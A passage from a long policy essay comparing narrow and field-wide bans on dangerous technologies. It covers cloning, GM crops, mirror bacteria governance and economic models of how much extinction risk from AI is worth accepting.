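Bijl and colleagues propose to avoid having to prove intent by grading laboratories on four things outsiders can observe: the technical risk of the work, how well managers oversee it, how careless the staff are, and how open the place is to audit and peer review. Each gets a grade from 1 to 4, the four grades can be averaged, and a result of 4 could trigger an investigation. Averaging seems a mistake, because a disciplined weapons programme might earn 1s for oversight and care and 4s for secrecy and dangerous work. Its average would be only 2.5, halfway between "probably peaceful but sloppy" and "clear violations". Judging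 laboratories by their conduct avoids this problem if a very bad grade on any one measure is enough to prompt a closer look.

Some members have broken the convention on a large scale, but whether anyone can enforce it is a separate question from what it prohibits. Its wording shows that a ban can cover an entire class of weapon without prohibiting the science behind it.

### Cloned babies and modified crops

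Human reproductive cloning is an easier case than germ weapons because the forbidden act is visible. To clone an animal, a biologist replaces the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell of the animal to be copied, then starts the egg dividing. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. With a human egg, the same steps can produce an embryo from which a researcher can take stem cells. To produce a cloned baby, someone must also place the embryo in a womb.

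In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation, but researchers could still apply for a licence to clone embryos for stem cells. The law therefore banned an application of cloning but left the capability in place. Prosecutors would have to show only that a doctor had placed such an embryo in a woman, without proving what anyone intended.

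Other governments thought a ban on reproductive cloning alone was too narrow. They argued that once laboratories had perfected the cloning of embryos, producing a cloned child would take only a simple operation. Many also objected on moral grounds to making embryos for research. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and almost every state opposed the practice. But the United States and a large group of allies insisted on banning all human cloning, the countries with research programmes refused, and the negotiators gave up on a treaty. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The insistence on a broader ban had prevented a binding ban on reproductive cloning.

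The predicted spread from cloning research to cloned babies has not happened so far. In 2013 researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, but there is still no confirmed birth of a cloned child. This is only modest evidence that narrow bans work, because hardly anyone wants to clone a baby and the few who do have other ways to have children. A narrow ban on something profitable or militarily useful would face far more pressure.

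A national ban on growing genetically modified crops is harder to classify. Since 2015, European Union law has let member states ban the growing of modified crops that the Union has approved, and more than half of the states chose to do so in all or part of their territory. These bans cover only a small part of genetic engineering. They do not affect insulin made by modified bacteria or laboratory research, and European farmers still feed their animals imported modified soya. Among crops, however, the bans are very broad. They cover both maize that makes its own insecticide and papaya that resists a virus, although a hazard in one need not exist in the other.

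How broad a ban is depends on what it is compared with, and the useful comparison is with the danger. If the danger is that modified maize will cross with a neighbour's maize, a ban on growing it addresses that, at least within the country. If the danger is that modified food harms people or animals, the ban does not address it, because the food is still imported. If only certain added genes are harmful, the ban covers far too much. Kurzweil, who took this last view, did not think all modified organisms were safe and wanted each product tested, but he saw no scientific basis for treating them all as inherently dangerous. Testing each product has drawbacks, as does refusing the crops.

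### Comparing a broad ban with a narrow one

A simple calculation shows the value of a narrow ban. Suppose a field has ten uses, each worth 10 units of benefit, and one also carries an expected loss of 200 (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). With no ban, the benefits total 100 and the expected loss is 200, so people are on average 100 worse off than if the field had never existed. A field ban gives up all ten uses, while a narrow ban gives up only the dangerous one. Either ban may prevent only part of the loss.

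| Policy | Benefits kept | Expected loss remaining | Net result | Gain compared with no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 100 | 200 | −100 | 0 |
| Field ban, prevents all of the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Field ban, prevents 80% | 0 | 40 | −40 | 60 |
| Narrow ban, prevents all of the loss | 90 | 0 | 90 | 190 |
| Narrow ban, prevents 55% | 90 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Narrow ban, prevents 35% | 90 | 130 | −40 | 60 |

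A perfect narrow ban is worth almost twice as much as a perfect field ban. Even an imperfect narrow ban does better than a perfect field ban if it prevents more than 55 per cent of the loss. If the field ban is only 80 per cent effective, that threshold falls to 35 per cent. It is therefore unfair to reject a narrow ban because it would let some of the danger through, unless a field ban would let through much less.

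The nine harmless uses are worth 90, or 45 per cent of the expected loss, so a narrow ban can be up to 45 percentage points less effective than a field ban and still be the better choice. That margin shrinks as the danger grows. If the expected loss were 2,000, the harmless uses would be worth only 4.5 per cent of it, and a narrow ban would have to prevent more than 95.5 per cent of the loss to beat a perfect field ban. Someone who believes that a field could destroy civilisation will give little weight to the lost benefits and prefer whichever ban is more effective. If the expected loss were below 90, even a narrow ban that prevented nothing would be better than a field ban.

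A broader ban also has to prevent more harm to be worth having. The field ban must prevent more than half of the expected loss to improve on doing nothing, whereas the narrow ban needs to prevent only 5 per cent. If Kurzweil is right that a field ban leaves the work to reckless people, the danger could rise. If the expected loss rose from 200 to 220, the field ban would leave everyone 120 worse off than no ban.

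The example takes each ban's effectiveness as given, but in practice effectiveness depends partly on how broad the ban is. Compliance with a broad ban is easier to check, although the Foresight Institute warned that people will ignore rules they find too restrictive. A broad ban also gives more companies and countries a reason to cheat or refuse to sign, as the cloning negotiations showed.

The share of people who obey a ban is also not the same as the share of the loss it prevents. The institute warned that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. How bad this is depends on where the danger comes from. If 10,000 careful laboratories each have a one in 10,000 chance of a disastrous accident, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent, and closing all but one of them cuts it to 0.01 per cent. If the danger comes from a single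 group that means to cause a disaster, and that group evades the ban, the ban prevents none of the loss, even with the same level of obedience.

The table's simplifications favour one side or the other. It counts every benefit as lost under a leaky field ban, although some useful work would probably continue illegally too. If useful and dangerous work leaked at the same rate, the narrow ban would need to be about 42 per cent effective, not 35, to match the leaky field ban. The table also leaves out the cost of enforcement and the still unknown uses that only a field ban would give up. If one of the nine harmless uses is a defence against the tenth, banning the field could increase the damage from whatever leaks through. An expected loss of 200 might mean a certain loss of 200 or a one in a million chance of losing 200 million, and people may reasonably refuse to treat those as equal, particularly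 if nobody could recover from the larger loss.

The example's most generous assumption is that a government can ban one use and leave the other nine intact. If the dangerous use shares its methods with five of the others, all six would have to be banned. A perfect narrow ban would then gain 140 instead of 190, and an imperfect one would have to prevent more than 80 per cent of the loss to beat a perfect field ban.

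## Whether the danger can be separated from the benefit

A narrow ban works only if a government can remove the dangerous use and leave the rest of the field alone. Von Neumann argued in his 1955 essay that no government could do this for long. Later writers accepted that useful and harmful techniques cannot be separated, but some took this as a reason to keep technology and others as a reason to give it up.

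### Von Neumann's argument

Von Neumann wrote in the essay that, since the eighteenth century, industrial countries had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. By the 1950s they were running out of room. Nuclear weapons worked faster than any plausible defence, and he expected people to learn to control the climate within a few decades, so that measures in the Arctic might alter the weather of temperate countries. He attributed the danger to the growth of technological power on a planet of fixed size, not to any single invention.

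That diagnosis already made a ban on one invention seem irrelevant, and he had other reasons for doubting it. He argued that the parts of technology, and the sciences underlying them, are so intertwined that in the long run people could hold one part back only by ending all technological progress. In the short run, useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he cited military secrecy, where officials had worked hard to keep classified research apart from open research but their successes lasted perhaps five years. He expected any division of a subject into useful and harmful parts to break down within about a decade.

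A ban on a dangerous technology has to last much longer than a military secret. Keeping a secret for five years is often enough, because a country gains by having a weapon before its rivals do. People can also gain by breaking a ban, since the forbidden techniques have military value and are already within reach of those doing useful work. Von Neumann thought that people would accept such a ban only after the disasters it was supposed to prevent. He observed that even the countries wrecked by the Second World War went straight back to the industrial way of life.

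The comparison with secrecy is weaker than he suggested. A secret is lost when one person talks or a foreign scientist repeats the experiment, but a ban on doing something can survive after everyone knows how to do it. Chemists have known how to make nerve agents since the 1930s. Nearly every state has nevertheless joined the treaty against chemical weapons, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, while factories went on making pesticides from related compounds. Syria broke the ban by using sarin after it joined, but the separation between the weapons and the pesticides has lasted far longer than a decade.

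The claim about the long run is harder to test because it has no date by which it should come true. A temporary delay can still be worthwhile, particularly when people use the time to prepare defences.

### How useful and harmful work overlap

Good and bad uses of a technology sometimes draw on the same knowledge. Von Neumann argued that even the most constructive scheme for controlling the climate would rest on insights that also served "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". States later tried to separate the uses by purpose, in a treaty opened for signature in 1977 that forbids hostile changes to the environment and permits peaceful ones. There has been little for the treaty to prevent, because nobody has learned to control the climate.

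Biologists have tried to separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge in practice. In 2011 two laboratories, one American and one Dutch, produced bird flu viruses that could pass between ferrets through the air. The natural virus had killed about half of the people known to have caught it from birds. Health officials wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread between mammals, but the list of mutations might also help someone make a virus that did. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which Michael Imperiale, who sat on the American board that reviewed the papers, described its decisions. The board first recommended publishing the general finding and giving the exact mutations only to people who needed them. After the laboratories revised their papers, it recommended publishing both papers. The attempt to separate the two kinds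 of knowledge had lasted a few months, much less than von Neumann's five years.

In other cases, the same equipment produces both the benefit and the danger. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A centrifuge plant raises this to between 3 and 5 per cent to make fuel for most power stations, and the same machines can raise it to about 90 per cent, which is enough for a bomb. Most of the work needed to reach 90 per cent is already done by the time the uranium is enriched enough for fuel. Reactors can also make both electricity and plutonium for bombs. When von Neumann wrote, reactor technology was about fifteen years old, and engineers had spent most of that time trying to make plutonium rather than electricity.

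Danger and benefit overlap most when the same finished product can be used for either. Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser, and mixed with fuel it is an explosive. A bomb of this type killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Inspecting the fertiliser doesn't reveal what the buyer intends to do with it, so governments control who buys it and how much, or require makers to dilute it.

Joy disagreed with von Neumann about nuclear technology. He wrote in 2000 that its commercial and military uses had been "reasonably separable" in 1945, and he thought those of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would be much harder to separate. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, supports von Neumann's view, because the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But about thirty countries now generate nuclear power and only nine have nuclear weapons,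 which supports Joy's.

Both men were partly right because they were looking at different stages of the work. Civil and military nuclear engineers use the same physics and much of the same equipment, but every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Because these materials are scarce, controlling them made it possible to separate two uses that otherwise overlapped almost completely. Software has no such ingredient, and neither does a germ that can multiply from a single cell, so a narrow ban in those fields would have to target some other step that only the dangerous work needs.

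### One premise, opposite conclusions

If nobody can separate a technology's benefits from its dangers, narrow bans will fail, and the only choices are to keep all of it or give it all up. This does not favour either choice. Kaczynski concluded that people must give up modern technology as a whole. Von Neumann described the problem in much the same way but called prohibition a "pseudosolution".

Such people differ partly in how they weigh the benefits against the harm. In the earlier example of a field with ten uses, a fully effective ban on the field left people 100 better off than no ban. If the expected loss were 50 instead of 200, the same ban would leave them 50 worse off, even if nobody could remove the dangerous use separately. Kurzweil could therefore agree with Kaczynski that the benefits and dangers are entangled and still want to keep technology.

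Kaczynski and von Neumann also disagree about whether people can stop developing technology. Kaczynski hoped for a revolution that would bring the industrial system down. Von Neumann found it hard to imagine his civilisation accepting even a limited prohibition, and his conclusion rested more on this doubt than on any comparison of benefits and dangers. He called technologies "always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly", but he did not try to show that the benefits exceeded the dangers he had described. Someone who shared his pessimism about bans could consistently believe that the world would be safer without nuclear physics.

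His alternative was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This is sensible advice where people can correct their mistakes, but less reassuring where one mistake would be final. If each of a hundred decisions has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance of avoiding it every time is only about 37 per cent. A narrow ban could also be one of the small, correct decisions, unless the danger is too entangled with the benefit to be banned separately.

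Kaczynski's and von Neumann's arguments both require the danger to be almost inseparable from the benefits. If a dangerous capability shares its methods with only a few other uses, people can give up those few and keep the rest, and neither conclusion follows. How much people would have to give up is a factual question, and the answer will differ from one danger to another. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to answer it for mirror life, where the feared harm is about as large as any in biology and the methods overlap with those used to develop promising medicines.

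### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. This property is called chirality, or handedness. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Molecules in a cell bind to each other largely according to shape, so one with the wrong handedness tends to bind poorly. With a few exceptions, living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA and RNA from right-handed units.

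A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror-image versions of an ordinary bacterium's molecules. Its parts would fit one another, so in isolation it should live and divide as an ordinary bacterium does. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Nobody has made one in a laboratory either, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says scientists might be able to in the next ten to thirty years.

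Until recently, some researchers were trying to build mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to teams in San Diego and at Yale to design and build them (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued in *Science* that nobody should create such organisms. The group that wrote it included specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease, and most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Two former enthusiasts wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they changed their minds when they learned how deadly the bacteria might be in the wild.

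Adamala and colleagues mainly fear that the immune system would barely respond to mirror bacteria. When an ordinary germ enters the body, immune cells cut up its proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which help to start the production of antibodies. The cutting enzymes fit proteins of normal handedness, and in experiments they cite, mirror proteins resisted cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria enter through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs all the time, and the body's defences normally kill them. If those defences barely responded, mirror bacteria could multiply inside the body without being adapted to it. Most germs can infect only certain hosts, but Adamala and colleagues worry that mirror bacteria could infect many species, because many kinds of animals, and plants too, rely on defences that recognise molecules by their shape.

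Outside the body, natural enemies keep ordinary bacteria in check. The most numerous are phages, viruses that infect bacteria and use the cell's machinery to copy themselves. A mirror cell's machinery could not read a normal phage's genes, so the phage could not reproduce. Amoebae and other predators might be unable to digest mirror bacteria, and most antibiotics that rival microbes release might not affect them. Mirror bacteria would have more trouble finding food, since many natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues judged that many environments contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow.

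They considered making mirror bacteria depend on a substance that does not exist in nature, much as the Foresight Institute had proposed for nanomachines. They rejected this because the bacteria might evolve out of the dependence, or a laboratory might make a mistake. Even if the safeguard never failed by accident, building a safe mirror bacterium would make it much easier for other people to make one without the safeguard.

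Against mirror bacteria, doctors might treat some patients with mirror antibiotics and farmers might plant resistant crops, but nobody could treat every wild animal, forest and ocean. The scientists' technical report, which runs to about 300 pages, warns in passages quoted by Micah Hanks of the website The Debrief that mirror bacteria might drive vulnerable species to extinction, and that releasing mirror phages to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm.

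All of this is inferred from the behaviour of single molecules and ordinary bacteria. The argument about phages is the strongest, because it follows from how phages reproduce. The argument about immunity is less certain. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports some researchers' objection that the sugar chains immune systems use to distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species. It is also unclear whether freedom from predators would make up for mirror bacteria's poor nutrition. Adamala and colleagues acknowledged this uncertainty, writing that they could not rule out a global catastrophe and asking for evidence against their view.

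Researchers can collect some of that evidence safely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, has run computer simulations which suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. Ireland reports that the centre has also listed questions that laboratories could answer without a mirror organism, including whether immune systems would detect the bacteria. If several of the answers were reassuring, the case for a ban would be weaker.

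### What the scientists would leave alone

Mirror-image molecules make promising drugs. As the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains, enzymes in the body quickly break down natural molecules but not their mirror versions, so a mirror-image drug could last longer. It may also be less likely to provoke an unwanted immune response. Both advantages arise because the body's molecules fit poorly with mirror-image ones, which is also what makes mirror bacteria frightening.

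Unlike mirror bacteria, a drug made of mirror molecules cannot multiply, and the body eventually gets rid of it. Two of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that mirror molecules cannot replicate in the environment or evolve to become more dangerous, and that work on them should continue. Mirror bacteria might one day be used to produce such drugs, but chemists can already make mirror molecules in other ways. For this reason, Adamala and colleagues considered the benefits of the bacteria too small to justify the risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found that, by most accounts, the bacteria lack substantial benefits.

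Their recommendations follow this difference, with a margin of safety around it.

| Work | Could the result multiply by itself? | What Adamala and colleagues recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror-image drugs and research molecules | No | No new restrictions |
| Synthetic cells of normal handedness | Some future versions could | Continue research that does not directly enable mirror bacteria |
| A complete set of mirror genes, or of the proteins a mirror cell would need | No, but it would bring mirror life much closer | Prevent anyone from making it |
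| Mirror bacteria, including versions with built-in safeguards | Yes | Do not create them, permit research with that aim or fund it |

The margin exists because a ban on the finished organism alone might come too late. If a laboratory could lawfully make every component, someone could break the ban in one short step. Adamala and colleagues wanted several difficult, slow and expensive steps to remain between permitted work and a mirror bacterium. They also suggested considering a system to monitor purchases of certain mirror-image materials. Inspectors could then count these materials, as they count plutonium.

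This proposal is a better answer to von Neumann than a claim that the two kinds of work have nothing in common, because it allows for the knowledge they share and tries to keep them far apart in practice. But the distance will shrink as methods improve, so the proposal calls for regular reviews of the rules. The neighbouring field of synthetic cells is moving quickly. According to The Scientist, researchers announced SpudCell, the first synthetic cell built from purified, non-living components, in July 2026. SpudCell has normal handedness and its makers were not trying to produce mirror life, but progress of this kind makes it easier to imagine how someone else might.

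The most contested case is a mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's protein-builder. It could make mirror-image drugs more cheaply, but it might also bring mirror life closer. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested it might be a red line, while the chemist Joel Schneider thought large technical hurdles might remain even after one was built. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland that he would prefer nobody to make one, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever took the next step. That condition would be hard to guarantee, because it depends on what everyone who learns the method goes on to do.

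Drawing the line too widely also causes problems. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, told the workshop that many bans on human cloning in the 1990s defined cloning so badly that they covered laboratory work as well as the cloned babies that worried legislators. Some bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s had covered embryo research in the same way. She wanted a clear definition of mirror biology before anyone made rules for it. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* that the controversy over a ban should lead to a more careful debate about precursor technologies, where most of the hard choices lie.

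### The response since the warning

Scientists accepted the central recommendation unusually quickly. In February 2025 a conference was held at Asilomar in California, fifty years after the meeting there that produced safety rules for recombinant DNA. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. The statement was one of 27 "entreaties" that participants drafted and revised over three months, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The two scientists writing in Think Global Health that year knew of nobody still trying to make mirror bacteria.

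Official bodies mostly agree about the danger but differ over how much to do. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, but Charo pointed out that nobody can enforce one. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board calls for international guardrails well before mirror organisms become possible.

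Funders also have some power to prevent mirror life, because creating it would take years of expensive work. Ireland reports that several American funders have refused to pay for research aimed at creating it. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has only added mirror biology to a list of subjects with potential for misuse. Fady was disappointed that no major scientific body had declared a moratorium by early 2026. He thought it "a simple ask" that nobody do research specifically aimed at creating mirror life, whatever people decided about ribosomes.

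The people most cautious about new rules were participants in the September 2025 workshop, who spoke for themselves and without the endorsement of the National Academies. Some thought natural barriers might stop anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism. The microbiologist Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to settle on measures for reducing the risk. Several asked for better evidence on how immune systems and ecosystems would respond. These doubts mainly concern how much of the surrounding research to restrict, and how soon, and none of them is an argument for building a mirror bacterium.

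In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue against waiting to restrict mirror life. Governments usually adjust their rules as they learn about a technology, but containing mirror life might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Kalra and colleagues think that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warnings, trust their own safeguards or want a weapon. They advise the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. This is easier to defend than most promises of unilateral restraint, because a mirror bacterium that spread everywhere would also harm the country that made it, so a government would gain little by having one.

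For ordinary synthetic cells, the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) recommends the gradual approach that Kalra and colleagues reject for mirror life. It concludes that these cells generally bring no fundamentally new category of risk, and it favours oversight that changes as evidence arrives. It treats a mirror microbe as a separate, hypothetical case for which governments may need to plan before the technology exists.

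### A field or a capability

Whether biologists have abandoned mirror biology depends partly on how they define the field. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, from October 2026, describes it as a new field that aims to recreate living cells in mirror image. By that definition, the scientists who stopped have given up nearly all of it. Most speakers at the National Academies workshop used the term more broadly, to include studying and making mirror molecules, with mirror life as one narrow and hypothetical part.

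The chemists who make mirror-image drugs use many of the same methods as the biologists who wanted to build mirror cells, and the chemists are continuing their work. People have given up only the ability to make a mirror organism that reproduces, and Adamala and colleagues would reconsider that if compelling evidence showed that the organisms were safe.

Mirror life is therefore a weak precedent for abandoning a whole field. It is also an unusually favourable case for a narrow ban, because the organism does not exist, no industry depends on it, and its main practical use has substitutes. Abandoning genetic engineering or AI would require people to give up things they already use.

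The restraint could still spread to more of the field. If regulators forbade mirror ribosomes, drug makers would lose a possible route to cheaper medicines, and each further restriction on components would take away something useful. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that experts had warned that unrelated research could inadvertently open the way to mirror life. Von Neumann expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to last about ten years. For mirror life, that period ends in December 2034, roughly the earliest date at which the scientists who issued the warning thought anyone could build a mirror organism.

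## How much danger is too much

Every technology can do some harm, so "too dangerous" has to mean more than capable of harm. Economists compare the danger with the potential benefits. Supporters of precaution reply that some losses are too large, or too hard to predict, for that comparison to work.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a technology will either succeed or kill everyone. Call the probability of extinction p, the value of the future without the technology V0, and the value of the future if the technology succeeds V1. If extinction counts as zero, using the technology is worth (1 − p) × V1 on average. That is more than V0 only when:

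p < 1 − V0/V1

If success would raise the value of the future from 100 to 125, the highest risk worth taking is 20 per cent, because an 80 per cent chance of 125 is worth 100. If success would double the value of the future, the limit is 50 per cent.

The difficulty is choosing V0 and V1. Someone who counts only people now alive will choose different numbers from someone who counts all future generations. Treating the bad outcome as extinction, with a value of zero, may also understate the danger, because a technology could lead to something worse, such as permanent enslavement. If the bad outcome counted as −100, the limit in the first example would fall from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent.

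The limit applies to the total risk, and small yearly risks add up. If people run a risk of p each year for n years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1 per cent a year for 50 years, the chance is about 39.5 per cent, nearly twice the 20 per cent that a rise from 100 to 125 would justify. To keep the total within 20 per cent over 50 years, people would have to keep the yearly risk below about 0.45 per cent.

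This assumes that the yearly risk never changes. If it started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every year, the total risk would never pass about 9.5 per cent, however long people used the technology. A small continuing risk is therefore much easier to accept if people are steadily getting better at controlling it.

### What a richer future is worth

In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumed that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, compared with the 2 per cent typical of American history, but that each year of use carries a fixed risk of extinction. He showed that people should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

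Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the first ratio is now about six. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the second ratio is ten, and people should use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent, the second ratio is five. The first ratio is already higher, so they should not use the AI at all. Jones said he had made up both risk figures, but they show that the answer can depend on a difference in risk that nobody knows how to measure.

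The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, then people facing a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction should use the AI for 40 years. They would then be consuming 55 times as much, after accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value fast enough that welfare has an upper limit, they should stop much sooner. In one such case they would stop after four and a half years, consuming 57 per cent more after accepting a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

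Jones's second model has a single risk at the start. Its cut-off comes from the break-even formula, with his measure of welfare replacing V0 and V1. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting. A higher number in the first column means that extra consumption loses its value faster.

| Jones's measure of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
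|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the middle row, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent because welfare has an upper limit and the average American is already close to it. In Jones's figures, that person's welfare is 6 and the limit is 7. Going straight from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of about 14 per cent if welfare would otherwise stay at 6. But ordinary growth would raise it towards 7 anyway, which halves the justified risk.

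Jones found the top row unappealing, because on slightly different assumptions people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. In the lower rows, which are closer to what economists usually assume, wealth alone justifies a risk of a few per cent at most. In a later paper, he cited a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

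If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the cut-off with 10 per cent growth would rise from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent in the middle row. It rises so much because an extra year of life can be worth as much as a year lost, while yet another holiday may add little to the life of someone who has already had many.

The effect is even larger if future welfare counts for nearly as much as present welfare. With infinite consumption but no change in lifespans, the middle row's cut-off then falls to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. With longer lives, it rises to 91.2 per cent. Jones kept the birth rate fixed, so the population grew faster when people lived longer. He argued that this assumption was not essential, since doubling lifespans with a constant number of births would still justify a risk of up to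 50 per cent. That is high, but well below 91.2 per cent, so the assumption about population matters.

Jones acknowledged that his model treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think extinction is much worse, and anyone who agrees would need lower cut-offs. He also left out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for this in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* and, after correcting an error in August 2025, found that a pause was best in some cases.

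Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk would be worthwhile in most of its scenarios, even with no weight given to future generations. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. The exceptions were scenarios in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. A risk below the cut-off may therefore still be unreasonable to take if people could first reduce it at moderate cost.

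### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom, who proposed the urn of inventions, has since calculated far higher limits than most of Jones's. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considered only people who already exist. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

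He thought building superintelligence was more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the common comparison, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so he calculated how long people should wait while researchers made AI safer. If the risk fell each year by a tenth of what remained, the best delay would be about eight months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and more than nine years for one of 50 per cent.

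These results change when people give less weight to distant years of life. If each year counts 3 per cent less than the one before, the delays become about two and a half years and eleven years. And if a starting risk of 50 per cent could not be reduced at all, people should never launch the system, so permanent relinquishment can be the best choice even on Bostrom's assumptions. For most cases he favoured moving quickly until the technology was ready and then pausing briefly before using it widely. He cautioned that his calculations did not by themselves support any policy.

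Bostrom noted that the probability of extinction could also stand for the share of people a launch would be expected to kill. By his measure, it would then be worth killing 97 per cent of humanity to give the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years each, because the average number of years left would rise slightly. Most people would consider that monstrous. An average takes no account of who dies for whose benefit, or of whether those who die agreed to it.

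When readers debated *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another reader pointed out that a few people might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a larger moral view and would not defend it as the whole. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström described support for faster AI development as "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

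The acceptable risk is much lower when future people count too. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept larger risks. This helps explain why careful calculations can produce limits as different as a few per cent and 97 per cent. It also suggests that the people who decide when to launch a system may favour a greater risk than humanity as a whole should.

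### Waiting to learn

People may also want to wait because they do not yet know how dangerous a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In the main example, the new technology has a 20 per cent chance of turning out to have seriously harmful uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology cannot go back to the old one.

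Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. With these figures, the probability falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40. The best plan is therefore to introduce the technology first in the industries where it could do the least damage, and extend it to the others as confidence grows. This takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent.

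Acemoglu and Lensman found that, surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do exceeds what it produces. They assumed that a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement also makes a disaster worse. Delay sacrifices relatively little, because most of the benefits of a fast-improving technology lie far in the future. In industries where the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

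Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage it does. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-made disinformation that harmed democracy. A tax on the technology would slow adoption, but a single rate could not stop the most harmful industries from adopting it first if they had little to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggested banning it in the most dangerous industries until the risk had fallen, while letting other industries decide whether to use it.

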